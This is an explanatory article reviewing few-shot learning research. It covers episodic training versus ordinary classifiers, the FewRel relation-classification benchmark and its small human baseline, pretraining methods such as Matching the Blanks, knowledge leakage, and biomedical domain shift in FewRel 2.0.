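| Ordinary training, new top layer | 42.1 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Ordinary training, cosine classifier | 48.2 | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| Matching network | 48.1 | 63.5 | 53.1 |
| Prototypical network | 44.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| MAML | 46.5 | 62.7 | 51.3 |
| Relation network | 49.3 | 66.6 | 57.7 |

(The bird test used a deeper encoder, so its scores are not comparable with the other columns.)

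On mini-ImageNet, the cosine baseline was about as accurate as the best meta-learner. On birds, the simplest method was the most accurate, and MAML, which is designed to adapt, was the least accurate. Chen and colleagues attribute this to too little adaptation: MAML took only a few gradient steps, while the baseline's new layer was trained for 100. Both MAML and the matching network improved a lot on the bird test when they adapted for longer.

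Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested whether MAML adapts by rapid learning or feature reuse. In rapid learning, the inner update substantially changes how the network represents its inputs. In feature reuse, the starting weights already give good embeddings and the inner update only attaches the new labels. They trained a network with MAML and then, at test time, froze every layer except the last. Accuracy on mini-ImageNet fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five.

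Next they also removed the last layer and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, as a matching network does. This scored 48.4% with one example and 61.5% with five. So a network trained to adapt did about as well without adapting, at least on new classes from the same collection. In practice, this makes MAML a way of training an encoder.

But their study also contains the best evidence for training in episodes. They compared encoders trained in different ways, using the same cosine rule at test time. In 1-shot tests, the encoder from MAML reached 48.4%, the encoder from ordinary classification 39.7%, and an untrained network 32.9%. MAML's lead over ordinary classification seems to conflict with the strong cosine baseline of Chen and colleagues, but the ordinary training probably differed. Chen and colleagues also used cosine similarity while training the encoder, which alone added six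 points in their 1-shot tests.

Feature reuse may also be a weakness of MAML. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), a variant called BOIL beats MAML when the test data come from a different dataset than the training data. BOIL's inner update changes the encoder but not the last layer, whereas Raghu and colleagues found that updating only the last layer was sufficient.

Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, isolated the effect of training in episodes. An episode's loss uses only the distances between support examples and queries, and ignores those between two queries or two support examples. A typical training episode of 20 classes, each with 5 support images and 15 queries, contains 400 images and so 79,800 pairs, of which the loss uses 300 × 100 = 30,000. Prototypes reduce this number further by averaging the support images of each class.

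They replaced the episodes with an older method, neighbourhood component analysis, which compares every image in a batch with every other and pulls together those with the same label. The encoder and the test were the same for all models, and they trained each model three times. On 5-way mini-ImageNet the results were:

| Training | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network, original episode settings | 59.8 | 75.4 |
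| Prototypical network, best episode settings found | 61.3 | 77.8 |
| All pairs, no episodes | 62.6 | 78.3 |

The non-episodic method's advantage over well-tuned episodes is small, about one point in one comparison and half a point in the other. Stronger evidence came from randomly deleting pairs from the non-episodic method. With as many pairs left as an episode uses, its accuracy fell to about that of the episodic models. Episodes therefore seemed only to reduce the amount of training signal. The models did not owe their accuracy to matching the training episode to the test, a principle Vinyals and colleagues had set out.

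The evidence for text is more limited and more mixed. Bao and colleagues included an ordinary classifier, trained on all the background classes and then fine-tuned on the support set. With the same convolutional encoder, it averaged 46.0% across the six collections in 1-shot tests, ahead of MAML at 42.6% and the prototypical network at 40.1%. With five examples, it led the prototypical network by 14 points. But in the BERT comparison by Dopierre and colleagues, the prototypical network beat the ordinary classifier by 12 points on intent detection and matched it on Amazon reviews. The 12-point gap may come from classifying by distance rather than from training in episodes, since the two models differed in both.

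Episodic training is still common. *Episode-specific Fine-tuning for Metric-based Few-shot Learners with Optimization-based Training* (2025) calls it "proven effective", and Gao and colleagues use it to train their text classifiers in 2026. Meta-learning has also moved to larger models and larger tasks. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) applies it to language models with seven or eight billion weights, where each task is a whole dataset. The methods it tests include Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that moves the starting weights part of the way towards the adapted ones, which in the one-weight example means from 0 towards 1.5.

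If episodes matter little, the background data probably matter a lot. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, measured their effect on eight image collections with matching, prototypical and relation networks. Compared with training on the support set alone, training on other classes from the same collection as the test raised accuracy by 33.4 points on average, and training on labelled data from a different collection raised it by 23.8. A standard benchmark adds the remaining 9.7 points by supplying thousands of labelled examples that closely resemble the test, which someone with a new problem and five examples would seldom have.

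The choice of outside data could matter more than whether a model trained on outside data at all. In 20-way 5-shot tests on handwritten characters, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the outside source, compared with 61.7% for training on other characters from the same collection. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also found that labelling the outside data made little difference. Training on unlabelled images gained 27.7 points, compared with 28.0 for labelled images.

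## How far behind people were the models on FewRel in 2018?

Han and colleagues found that people outscored their best model by 23 and 29 points, which is too much to be chance. But the human scores seem to come from fewer than 200 answers in all, and the same kind of model scored more than five points higher when the same research group reported results for it again in 2019.

### How Han and colleagues built FewRel

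Labelling 70,000 sentences from scratch is slow, so Han and colleagues started with automatic labels. They matched Wikipedia's text to Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as (London, capital of, U.K.). When a sentence mentioned both entities of a fact, they took the sentence as a candidate example of that fact's relation. They identified many of the entities from links in the articles and found others with a name-recognition program.

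This shortcut, called distant supervision, produces many wrong labels. Sabo and colleagues give the example of a sentence that mentions Barack Obama and Hawaii. It would get the label born_in even if it described a visit decades later.

Before anyone checked the labels, Han and colleagues kept only one sentence per pair of entities within each relation, because a classifier trained on many sentences with the same pair may memorise the pair and ignore the rest of the sentence. They then dropped every relation with fewer than 1,000 sentences and drew 1,000 at random from each of the rest. That left 122 relations and 122,000 sentences.

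Human annotators then checked the sentences one at a time. For each sentence, they saw the two entities and the name and description of the proposed relation, and judged whether the relation followed from the sentence alone. They also rejected incomplete sentences and those in which the software had linked a name to the wrong entity. Two people judged every sentence, and a third decided if they disagreed, so the check took at least 244,000 judgments. In 105 relations, at least 700 of the 1,000 sentences passed. Han and colleagues kept the 100 relations on which annotators agreed most.

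The labels are therefore fairly clean, but the procedure also favours people a little. The dataset includes only sentences that two readers judged to express their relation, and it excludes the relations that readers found hardest to agree on.

Annotators judged whether a sentence expressed the proposed relation but didn't have to rule out others, so a query could have more than one right answer. The sentence about London being the capital of the U.K. also implies that London is in the U.K. If an episode included both relations, a person could give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong.

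The sentences of the 20 test relations are secret, so researchers who want an official score have to submit their model to THUNLP, the language-processing group at Tsinghua University that runs the benchmark. This keeps models from training on the test sentences, but it also means that outsiders can't repeat the human test on them. THUNLP's code page gives 100 sentences per relation, while the paper gives 700. I don't think the difference matters, since either number allows far more episodes than anyone could use.

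### The scores

All the few-shot methods in the comparison used the same encoder, a convolutional neural network (CNN). It represents each word by numbers for its meaning and its distance from the two marked entities, computes features from a small window that slides along the sentence, and keeps each feature's highest value across the sentence. Gao and colleagues used a version with a three-word window and 230 features in their work on attention-weighted prototypes. This was a modest encoder even for late 2018, when BERT came out.

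Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| | 5-way 1-shot | 10-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 10-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CNN | 44.21 | 27.30 | 68.66 | 55.04 |
| Nearest neighbour (CNN) | 54.67 | 41.24 | 68.77 | 55.87 |
| Meta Network | 64.46 | 53.96 | 80.57 | 69.23 |
| Graph neural network | 66.23 | 46.27 | 81.28 | 64.02 |
| SNAIL | 67.29 | 53.28 | 79.40 | 68.33 |
| Prototypical network | 69.20 | 56.44 | 84.79 | 75.55 |
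| People | 92.22 | 85.88 | – | – |

The prototypical network, the best model in every column, scored 69.20% with five relations, 23.02 points below people's 92.22%. With ten relations it scored 56.44%, 29.44 points below people's 85.88%. The network got about 31 of every 100 queries wrong with five relations, about four times as many as people (8), and about 44 wrong with ten relations, about three times as many as people (14). Because the gap in points grew while the ratio of errors shrank, the wider gap is not strong evidence that the network was further behind people on the harder test.

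Even with five examples of each relation, the prototypical network reached 84.79% accuracy in the 5-way test, about seven points below people who had seen just one example of each.

The first two rows come from an ordinary classifier trained on the 64 background relations. Han and colleagues adjusted only its output layer on the support set for the fine-tuned version, and left the network unchanged for nearest neighbour. The two were level with five examples, but nearest neighbour was ten points better with one, perhaps because a single sentence is too little to fit even one layer.

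The comparison between nearest neighbour and the prototypical network is more informative. With one example per relation, both methods pick the closest support sentence, so the 14.5-point gap between them must come mainly from how their encoders were trained. Nearest neighbour's encoder was trained as an ordinary classifier, while the prototypical network's was trained in episodes, by comparing distances. This is better evidence for episodic training than most of the image studies provide, although Han and colleagues may have put less effort into tuning the ordinary classifier. A different encoder, which takes the highest feature values separately for different stretches of the sentence, raised nearest neighbour to 60.28% but made the few-shot methods 3 to 10 points worse, so it isn't obvious which encoder gives the fair comparison.

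### The same network, five points better

A prototypical network with a CNN encoder scores 74.52% on the 5-way 1-shot test and 62.38% on the 10-way test, according to the benchmark's official leaderboard, THUNLP's *Welcome to FewRel*. *FewRel 2.0* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports the same figures. People scored 17.70 and 23.50 points higher.

The most likely reason for the rise is a change in training. Snell and colleagues had recommended training on episodes with more classes than the test uses. Gao and colleagues did this on FewRel, with 20 relations per training episode, and their plain prototypical network reached 89.05% in 5-way 5-shot episodes, compared with 84.79% in 2018. They also tuned other settings, so the number of classes may not explain the whole rise.

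Nearly a quarter of the original 23-point gap disappeared without a new idea, so the 2018 comparison partly measured how well the models had been set up. The leaderboard still lists the 2018 scores for SNAIL, Meta Networks and the graph network, and it doesn't show how much they would have improved with better training.

### How people took the test

For each question, a human labeller saw a query and five or ten example sentences, one per relation, and picked the relation that the query belonged to. Han and colleagues gave the labellers no relation names or other information. In the Euler episode, a labeller would have read that Newton was president of the Royal Society without being told that the relation was called member_of.

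This is close to what the models received, which makes the comparison fairer. Telling people the names of the relations would probably have raised their scores, but it would also have given them a definition that the models lacked. People still had the advantage of a lifetime of reading. They could recognise London and Newton, while the CNN started with little more than numbers representing individual words.

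Han and colleagues tested people only with one example per relation, because they considered the five-example episodes easier. It's reasonable to guess that people would have scored above 92% on those episodes. But the gap between people and models wasn't measured in two of the four settings, and a model's five-shot score isn't directly comparable with the human one-shot score.

The human accuracies have margins of ±5.53 points for 5-way episodes and ±7.40 for 10-way. In the main text of their paper, Han and colleagues don't define these margins or state how many people took part and how many episodes they answered. The numbers themselves give a strong hint, however. If a share p of n answers is correct, the usual 95% margin of error is

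1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Getting 83 of 90 answers right gives an accuracy of 92.22% with a margin of 5.53 points, and 73 of 85 gives 85.88% with a margin of 7.40 points. Both results match the published figures to two decimal places, and no other number of answers fits if the margins were calculated this way. So the human baseline almost certainly consists of 90 answers in one setting and 85 in the other, far fewer than the 244,000 judgments that went into the dataset.

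Even if human accuracy was at the bottom of its range, people were clearly better than both models at learning a relation from one sentence. In the 5-way test, the bottom of the range is 86.7%, which is 17 points above the 2018 prototypical network and 12 above the improved one. In the 10-way test, it is 78.5%, which is 22 and 16 points above them, respectively.

There are too few human answers to show whether people cope better than the prototypical network with more classes. Human accuracy fell by 6.3 points between five and ten relations, and the network's fell by 12.8. But the margin of error on the human fall is about nine points either way, so the true fall could be as large as the network's or close to nothing. Small leads over people are also uncertain. When a model passed the human score in the 5-way test in February 2019, its lead was 1.6 points, well inside the human margin of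 error.

The margin also accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for differences between people. The 90 answers could have come from 90 labellers or from two, and if there were only a few, one careless or unusually sharp labeller would have moved the average a good deal. It also matters whether the score describes a typical individual or a group. If five people, each right 92.22% of the time, answered every question and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the hard questions, so the gain would be smaller, but a majority-vote baseline would still have looked quite different.

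Such omissions are common. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) found that well-known language benchmarks often omit the number and background of the people tested, and that some use a majority vote while others average individual scores. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of answering questions about images. About half gave no human score, and another 27.7% gave one but not the number of participants. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) checked 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

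Test conditions can affect human accuracy a lot. Kang and colleagues had people answer the same image questions under four arrangements, varying how long they saw the image and whether they read the question first. Accuracy differed by 14 points between the worst and best arrangements, and by up to 24 points on a single benchmark. The effect on FewRel would presumably be smaller, because reading a sentence isn't like glimpsing a photograph for 80 milliseconds. Still, a labeller in a hurry might miss a relation they would find on a second reading, and there is no record of how much time people had on FewRel.

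People's score could also shift by a few points depending on which relations they saw. THUNLP reports, for example, that one later model reached 85.66% on FewRel's 16 tuning relations and 88.32% on the 20 test relations.

### Four sentences about where someone studied

Han and colleagues thought the hardest thing about FewRel was the variety of ways to express one relation. They gave four example sentences, all labelled educated_at, that require different skills to understand.

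The first sentence, an example of a simple pattern, states that Chris Bohjalian graduated from Amherst College, where he "was a member of" the Phi Beta Kappa Society. The words "graduated from" stand between the person and the college, and a three-word window can detect them. If the episode also included the relation member_of, the classifier would have to notice that the second marked entity is the college, not the society.

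**Common sense.** In one example, James Alty obtained first-class honours in physics at Liverpool University. The sentence doesn't mention studying or graduating, so a reader has to know that first-class honours is a degree result and that people get their degrees from the university where they studied. Someone unfamiliar with the British system might take it for a prize.

Some relations have to be inferred through logical reasoning. One example sentence describes an unnamed man who was a professor at Reed College, where he taught Steve Jobs. It doesn't state that Jobs studied at Reed, but a reader can infer this because someone a professor teaches at a college is normally a student there.

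This sentence is hard for the CNN because the phrase "professor at Reed College" strongly suggests employment and is right next to one of the marked entities. The network's distance numbers do encode that "taught" comes just before Jobs, but the network collects the strongest signals from separate windows and has no step for reasoning from one to the next. If the episode also contained a relation for employers, the query could easily land closer to that one.

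One example that requires co-reference reasoning describes Cesare Borgia and a friend accompanying each other during "their studies" at the University of Pisa. The reader has to work out that "their" refers to both Borgia and the friend, who appears only as "he". The clue "studies" is close to the university but far from Borgia's name, which is near the start of the sentence.

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019) used the same four categories for relations in whole documents in *DocRED*, a later dataset from the same laboratory. They describe logical reasoning as linking two entities through a third, which in the Reed sentence is the professor. In their sample, 38.9% of relations needed only pattern recognition, and logical reasoning was the most common of the other kinds, at 26.6%. Those shares don't apply to FewRel, because Yao and colleagues chose documents that would require reasoning and many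 of their relations span several sentences. Han and colleagues published no such count, so it isn't known how much of the gap came from the difficult sentences and how much from ordinary ones that the CNN embedded badly.

In a 1-shot episode, this difficulty affects both the query and the support example, since either can be any kind of sentence. If the support example is the Reed sentence and the query is the one about Alty, they share almost no useful words. A person can infer from each that someone was a student somewhere and match them on that basis. A metric-based model relies only on the distance between their embeddings, so it succeeds only if training on other relations happened to place these two sentences close together.

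Some relations are also close in meaning. Gao and colleagues describe an episode with the relations "facet of" and "series", which both express that one thing belongs to another. The query was about a song in an episode of the sitcom *American Dad!*, and the right answer was "series". The prototypical network chose "facet of", even with two examples of each relation. People who weren't given the relation names would also have to work out the difference from the examples, and someone who saw only one sentence for "facet of" might well guess wrong. Episodes like this probably account for some of the 7 human mistakes in 90, and a 10-way episode has more chances for such mistakes because it has nine wrong relations instead of four.

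## Did pretraining close the gap?

The human scores on FewRel went unbeaten for about four months. On 26 February 2019, a model from Google Research took first place on THUNLP's leaderboard with 93.86% on the 5-way 1-shot test, where people had scored 92.22%, and 89.20% on the 10-way 1-shot test, where people had scored 85.88%. The previous leader, from January, had scored 82.98% and 73.59% on the same tests.

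In *Matching the Blanks*, Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues (2019) took the large version of BERT, gave it a second round of pretraining designed for relations, and then fine-tuned it on FewRel's 64 background relations. The second round needed no human labels.

### Marking the two names

To show a relation classifier which two names the question is about, Baldini Soares and colleagues insert special symbols, called entity markers, before and after each name. BERT turns every word and symbol into a list of 1,024 numbers that depends on the whole sentence. The model joins the lists for the two opening markers into one embedding of 2,048 numbers. To compare a query with a support example, it takes the inner product of their embeddings, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. It then gives the query the same relation as the support example with the highest inner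 product.

The table compares this design with three others. The first score column gives accuracy in 5-way 1-shot episodes on FewRel's 16 tuning relations. The second gives F1 in ordinary classification, with plenty of labelled examples, on TACRED, the collection of news sentences later used to make Few-Shot TACRED.

| Design | FewRel accuracy | TACRED F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No markers, one embedding for the whole sentence | 85.2 | 23.4 |
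| Markers, one embedding for the whole sentence | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| Markers, highest values across the words of each name | 87.6 | 69.5 |
| Markers, embeddings of the two opening markers | 88.9 | 70.1 |

Without markers, BERT isn't told which names matter, and its score on TACRED's news sentences drops sharply. On FewRel, it scores no lower than the same design with markers. This is partly because each FewRel question offers only five relations, while TACRED has 42 classes including "no relation". It also seems that a typical FewRel sentence, unlike the sentence about Satya Nadella, Microsoft and Wired, has one dominant relation, which a model can identify without knowing which names to look at.

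### Matching the blanks

The second round of pretraining assumes that two passages naming the same two entities probably state the same relation between them, because text on the web is repetitive. For example, two passages that name Leibniz and the Prussian Academy of Sciences probably both concern his membership, so a model can learn that the passages belong together without anyone labelling them member_of.

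Baldini Soares and colleagues ran software over English Wikipedia to identify the entities, and collected passages that mention two of them close together. They then trained BERT to judge pairs of passages. If the embeddings of two passages are a and b, the model's estimate that they state the same relation is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·b))

where a·b is the inner product. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, the most similar passages would get the lowest probability.) An inner product of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and an inner product of 0 gives 0.5. The loss is −log p when the passages name the same two entities and −log(1 − p) when they don't. An inner product of 2 therefore costs the model 0.13 for a matching pair and 2.13 for a mismatched one, and training raises the inner products of matching pairs and lowers the others.

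On its own, this exercise would teach the model almost nothing about relations. It could get nearly every pair right by checking whether the names match, which the entity software already does. So Baldini Soares and colleagues replace many of the names with a blank symbol. The model then has to match the passages by the rest of their wording, which expresses the relation. They keep some names because FewRel's sentences contain no blanks, and a model trained only on blanks might handle real names badly.

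The paper is unclear about how many names they hide, because it gives 0.7 in one place as the probability of keeping a name and in another as the probability of hiding it. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, rebuilt the method, tried hiding 30% and 70% of names, and settled on 70%. Hiding 70% also makes the task harder, because two matching passages then have a visible name in common only 17% of the time, compared with 74% when hiding 30%.

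Two random Wikipedia passages are usually about unrelated topics, so if the mismatched pairs were chosen at random, the model could tell them from matching pairs by topic alone. Baldini Soares and colleagues therefore use hard negatives, which are pairs of passages that share one entity but differ in the other. They generated 600 million pairs in total, about half of them matching and half hard negatives.

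Their example concerns the programmer Brian Kernighan:

- The first passage reports that Kernighan, then at Bell Labs, published *Software Tools* in 1976, a book inspired by the Unix operating system.
- The second describes the influence of the *Software Tools* series and what became of Ratfor, another of Kernighan's projects.
- The third reports that Kernighan worked at Bell Labs alongside the creators of Unix. Its two marked entities are Kernighan and Unix.

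The first two passages match, and the third matches neither. But the first and third both mention Bell Labs and Unix, so a model that relied on shared words would pair them. To match the passages correctly, the model has to distinguish writing a book from working alongside the people who made an operating system.

The example also shows a weakness, since the second passage never states that Kernighan wrote the books. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototypical Representation Learning for Relation Extraction*, call the assumption imprecise because it ignores context. Distant supervision has a similar problem. When they hand-checked 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with distantly supervised labels, only 46.3% of the labels were right. Peng and colleagues, whose own method is also noisy, argue that the noise is tolerable because pretraining only has to give better embeddings than plain BERT,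 and the clean labels come later.

### How much the labels mattered

Baldini Soares and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with fewer FewRel labels, using either fewer relations or fewer examples of each. The table gives accuracy in 5-way 1-shot episodes on the tuning relations. With all 44,800 labels, the CNN prototypical network of 2018 scored 71.6%.

| FewRel labels used in training | Plain BERT | With blank-matching pretraining |
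|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| 5 relations × 700 examples = 3,500 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| 64 relations × 5 examples = 320 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 16 relations × 700 examples = 11,200 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| 64 relations × 20 examples = 1,280 | 85.1 | 88.4 |
| 32 relations × 700 examples = 22,400 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| 64 relations × 700 examples = 44,800 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Without any FewRel training, the Google model beat the fully trained CNN by 8.8 points, and by 12.7 points in 10-way episodes. Even plain BERT, without any relation labels, was slightly ahead of the CNN.

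With all the labels, however, matching the blanks added only 1.2 points to plain BERT. Most of the rise from 71.6% to 90.1% therefore came from BERT's general pretraining and its size, as it is a far larger network than the CNN. Matching the blanks mainly reduced the number of labels needed. Baldini Soares and colleagues report that it equalled plain BERT trained on all the FewRel training data while using only 6% of that data.

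The number of relations in the training data mattered much more than the number of labels. Plain BERT did better with 320 labels spread over 64 relations than with 3,500 labels on five, and about as well as with 11,200 labels on 16. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern with their own method. This makes sense if the model is learning which kinds of difference separate one relation from another, because it would learn little about that from a 700th example of capital_of. When labelling data for a few-shot classifier, it is probably better to label a few examples of many classes.

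Google did not release the model, so other groups rebuilt it with the smaller version of BERT and fewer than a million Wikipedia sentences. In both rebuilds, the advantage over plain BERT nearly vanished. Peng and colleagues got 91.1% in the 5-way 1-shot test and 84.3% in the 10-way, compared with 91.1% and 84.2% for plain BERT. Ding and colleagues got 89.09% and 82.17%, compared with 88.70% and 81.93%. All of these scores are below the human ones. Either the method needs as much text as Google used, or the larger BERT was responsible for much of the result.

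Baldini Soares and colleagues give no test score for the larger BERT without the special pretraining. If it trailed the version with that pretraining by 1.2 points on the test relations, as it did on the tuning relations, it would have scored about 92.7% in the 5-way test, about the same as people.

### A lead of two answers

Baldini Soares and colleagues write that their model beat the "human upper bound", but the human score is an average, probably over 90 answers in the 5-way setting and 85 in the 10-way. People would have regained the lead with two more right answers in the 5-way test, which would have raised their score to 94.44%, and with three more in the 10-way test.

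The model's leads are well inside the human margins of error in both settings, and the choice of relations changes its score by more than its lead. On the tuning relations it scored 90.1% in 5-way episodes and roughly 83.5% in 10-way ones, both below the human figures. The evidence supports a tie, a large improvement on the earlier deficits of 23 and 29 points.

### Higher scores, with definitions

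The latest entries on THUNLP's page are from June 2020, when the Google model was still first. The runner-up scored 91.61% on the 5-way 1-shot test and 86.78% on the 10-way 1-shot test, so it beat people only on the 10-way test. Later scores appear mostly in papers.

Peng and colleagues loosened the rule about identical names so that, in their pretraining, two sentences match if Wikidata lists the same relation for both pairs of entities. A sentence about Elon Musk founding SpaceX can then match one about Bill Gates and Microsoft, which gives the model more varied wordings of each relation. Their model scored 95.1% and 91.2% with the smaller BERT. Ding and colleagues, who trained a prototype for each Wikidata relation during pretraining, scored about 92.5% and 86.4%.

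The highest scores are from 2022 and 2023. *Better Few-Shot Relation Extraction with Label Prompt Dropout* (Zhang and Lu, 2022) reports 98.17% and 96.66%, and *Synergistic Anchored Contrastive Pre-training for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (Luo, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports 97.88% and 96.65%. At face value, these models make about a quarter as many mistakes as people.

But both models had information that the human labellers lacked. Zhang and Lu put a description of the relation in front of each support sentence, so that a sentence about Beijing and the 2022 Winter Olympics began with "location of event". During training they removed the description at random so that the model wouldn't rely on it entirely. Luo and colleagues got their best result by adding their pretraining to an existing method that also uses descriptions.

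Descriptions help a lot. In one of Zhang and Lu's experiments without Wikipedia pretraining, 10-way 1-shot accuracy on the tuning relations was 79.61% with descriptions and 75.59% when they were withheld at test time. Descriptions also seem to make the examples almost redundant, since Zhang and Lu's best model scored 98.17% with one example per relation and 98.29% with five. When Luo and colleagues added their pretraining to a plain prototypical network, which gets no descriptions at test time, it scored 95.35% and 91.02%. Those figures are closer to a fair comparison with people, and they are still higher than the human scores.

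### What the models had read

FewRel's sentences come from Wikipedia, and so did the text for all of this relation pretraining. Baldini Soares and colleagues do not mention keeping FewRel's test sentences out of their 600 million pairs. Peng and colleagues removed every entity pair that occurs in the test set from their pretraining data, so their model could not have memorised those facts.

Zhang and Lu argue that this isn't enough, because Wikidata supplies both the relations for FewRel and the automatic labels for the pretraining. A model can therefore practise on the test relations, under their own labels, before the test. Zhang and Lu call this "knowledge leakage". To measure it, they deleted all 100 FewRel relations from the pretraining data, which cut it from 773,307 sentences to 331,445, and retrained the models. All the models in the table use the smaller BERT.

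| | 5-way 1-shot | 10-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.22 | 85.88 |
| Plain BERT, no relation pretraining | 89.13 | 82.77 |
| Peng and colleagues' method, all relations | 95.10 | 91.20 |
| Peng and colleagues' method, FewRel relations removed | 90.85 | 83.89 |
| Zhang and Lu's method, all relations | 98.17 | 96.66 |
| Zhang and Lu's method, FewRel relations removed | 95.12 | 90.73 |

With FewRel's relations removed from the pretraining data, Peng and colleagues' method lost most of its advantage over plain BERT and scored below people. Zhang and Lu's method still scored above people, but it used the relation descriptions.

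The deleted sentences had helped only with the relations they covered, so the smaller collection was not simply worse for training. In Zhang and Lu's results on biomedical sentences, where none of the relations overlap with the pretraining data, both methods did slightly better after the deletion, despite training on less than half as much text.

The objection is weaker against matching the blanks, which uses no relation labels. But the model still trained on passages about the test relations and learned to group some of them together.

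Peng and colleagues also tested BERT on the two names alone, without the rest of the sentence. It scored 70.1% in the 5-way 1-shot test and 57.5% in the 10-way, about the same as the 2018 prototypical network managed with whole sentences. The names show what types of entity are involved. For example, a person and a university suggest educated_at, and few other relations in the episode are likely to fit. FewRel allows only one sentence per pair of entities, but this doesn't hide their types. When Peng and colleagues hid the names and kept the rest of the sentence, BERT scored 86.6% and 77.9%, so most of the information is in the wording.

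After pretraining, FewRel no longer measures how well a model learns a new relation from one sentence, because the model has already met the relations in its training text. The human score never measured that either, because the labellers also knew the relations beforehand. An adult who reads that London is the capital of the U.K. already knows what a capital is, and only has to recognise which relation the example illustrates. In that respect, the 2018 comparison was the unfair one, since the CNN had been trained on almost no text.

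Some of these models trained on sentences sorted by Wikidata's relations, which no one studies at school. The fairest single comparison is therefore probably Peng and colleagues' method after the deletion, with no descriptions and no labelled practice on the test relations. It is 1.4 points behind people in the 5-way test and 2.0 behind in the 10-way, again well within the human margins. Its score still reflects BERT's general pretraining, as the human score reflects a lifetime of reading.

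By 2026, FewRel had become a basic check. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe it as "generally considered an easy dataset". They expected high scores on it and planned to treat low ones as a sign that they had picked the wrong signals inside the language models they were studying. A linear classifier that read those signals and was trained only on each episode's 25 support sentences reached 91.09% in 5-way 5-shot episodes on a slightly simplified version of the tuning set. Some recent work deliberately makes the task harder. For instance, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Denoising Model for Robust Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, study episodes in which some of the support examples have the wrong label. Scores are much lower on FewRel 2.0 and Few-Shot TACRED, which drop some of the conditions that make the original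 test easy.

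## Why do scores fall when the test is made more realistic?

In the original FewRel test, the training and test sentences both came from Wikipedia, and every query belonged to one of the five or ten relations the classifier had to choose from. Both conditions made the test easier, and real uses seldom meet either. A medical researcher who trains a classifier on Wikipedia has to run it on medical papers, where most sentences state none of the relations the researcher cares about.

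### From Wikipedia to medical papers

*FewRel 2.0* keeps FewRel's training relations but uses a new test set. Gao and colleagues matched sentences from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to facts in UMLS, a large medical knowledge base, and had annotators check the matches, as for the first FewRel. The new test set has 25 relations with 100 sentences each.

In one example, the first support sentence states that the drug ribavirin is essential in treating hepatitis C (the relation may_treat), and the second states that boys with Prader-Willi syndrome often have an undescended testicle (manifestation_of). The query states that thiabendazole was effective in eradicating a strongyloides infection. A reader who has never heard of thiabendazole or strongyloides can still see that the query is about a treatment.

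Gao and colleagues tested the graph network, the prototypical network and their own new model, BERT-PAIR. BERT-PAIR joins the query and one support sentence into a single text, and BERT scores whether the two state the same relation. Because it doesn't embed the sentences separately, the network can compare them word by word. The table gives accuracy in 5-way episodes for models trained only on Wikipedia relations. The "adversarial" rows are explained below.

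| Model | Wikipedia, 1-shot | Biomedical, 1-shot | Wikipedia, 5-shot | Biomedical, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network (CNN) | 66.23 | 27.94 | 81.28 | 29.33 |
| Prototypical network (CNN) | 74.52 | 35.09 | 88.40 | 49.37 |
| Same, adversarial | 70.28 | 42.21 | 84.63 | 58.71 |
| Prototypical network (BERT) | 80.68 | 40.12 | 89.60 | 51.50 |
| Same, adversarial | 73.35 | 41.90 | 82.30 | 54.74 |
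| BERT-PAIR | 88.32 | 56.25 | 93.22 | 67.44 |

BERT-PAIR lost 32 points in the 1-shot test but was still the best model. The graph network scored about eight points above chance, and four more examples of each relation hardly helped it. The rules it learned for connecting sentences seem to have been specific to Wikipedia.

Adversarial training is a common remedy for a change of domain. It adds a small network, the discriminator, which predicts from a sentence's embedding whether the sentence came from Wikipedia or PubMed. The encoder trains on the few-shot task and also trains to make the discriminator's predictions wrong. If this works, the embeddings contain little information about where a sentence came from, and what the model learned on Wikipedia should transfer better. The method needs biomedical text, but the text doesn't have to be labelled.

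Adversarial training raised the CNN encoder's score on biomedical text by 7 points with one example and 9 with five. It raised BERT's by about 2 and 3. On Wikipedia, it lowered 1-shot scores by 4 points for the CNN and 7 for BERT, presumably because it removed some features that were useful there.

Adding labelled biomedical examples to the training data helped more. Gao and colleagues moved 10 of the 25 biomedical relations there from the test and retrained BERT-PAIR. This added 1,000 sentences, equal to about 2% of FewRel's training labels. Accuracy rose by 16 points in the 1-shot test, to 72.30%, and by 13 in the 5-shot test, to 80.50%. However, the ten relations came from the same papers and knowledge base as the test, and a user with a new problem may not have labelled data that similar to it. The test also had 10 fewer relations after the move, so the scores before and after aren't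 strictly comparable.

The 16 points may also be an overestimate. The leaderboard for Han and colleagues' benchmark lists BERT-PAIR at 67.41% on the biomedical 1-shot test, 11 points above the published 56.25%, with no explanation for the difference. If the leaderboard is right, the extra labels added 5 points in the 1-shot test and 2 in the 5-shot test.

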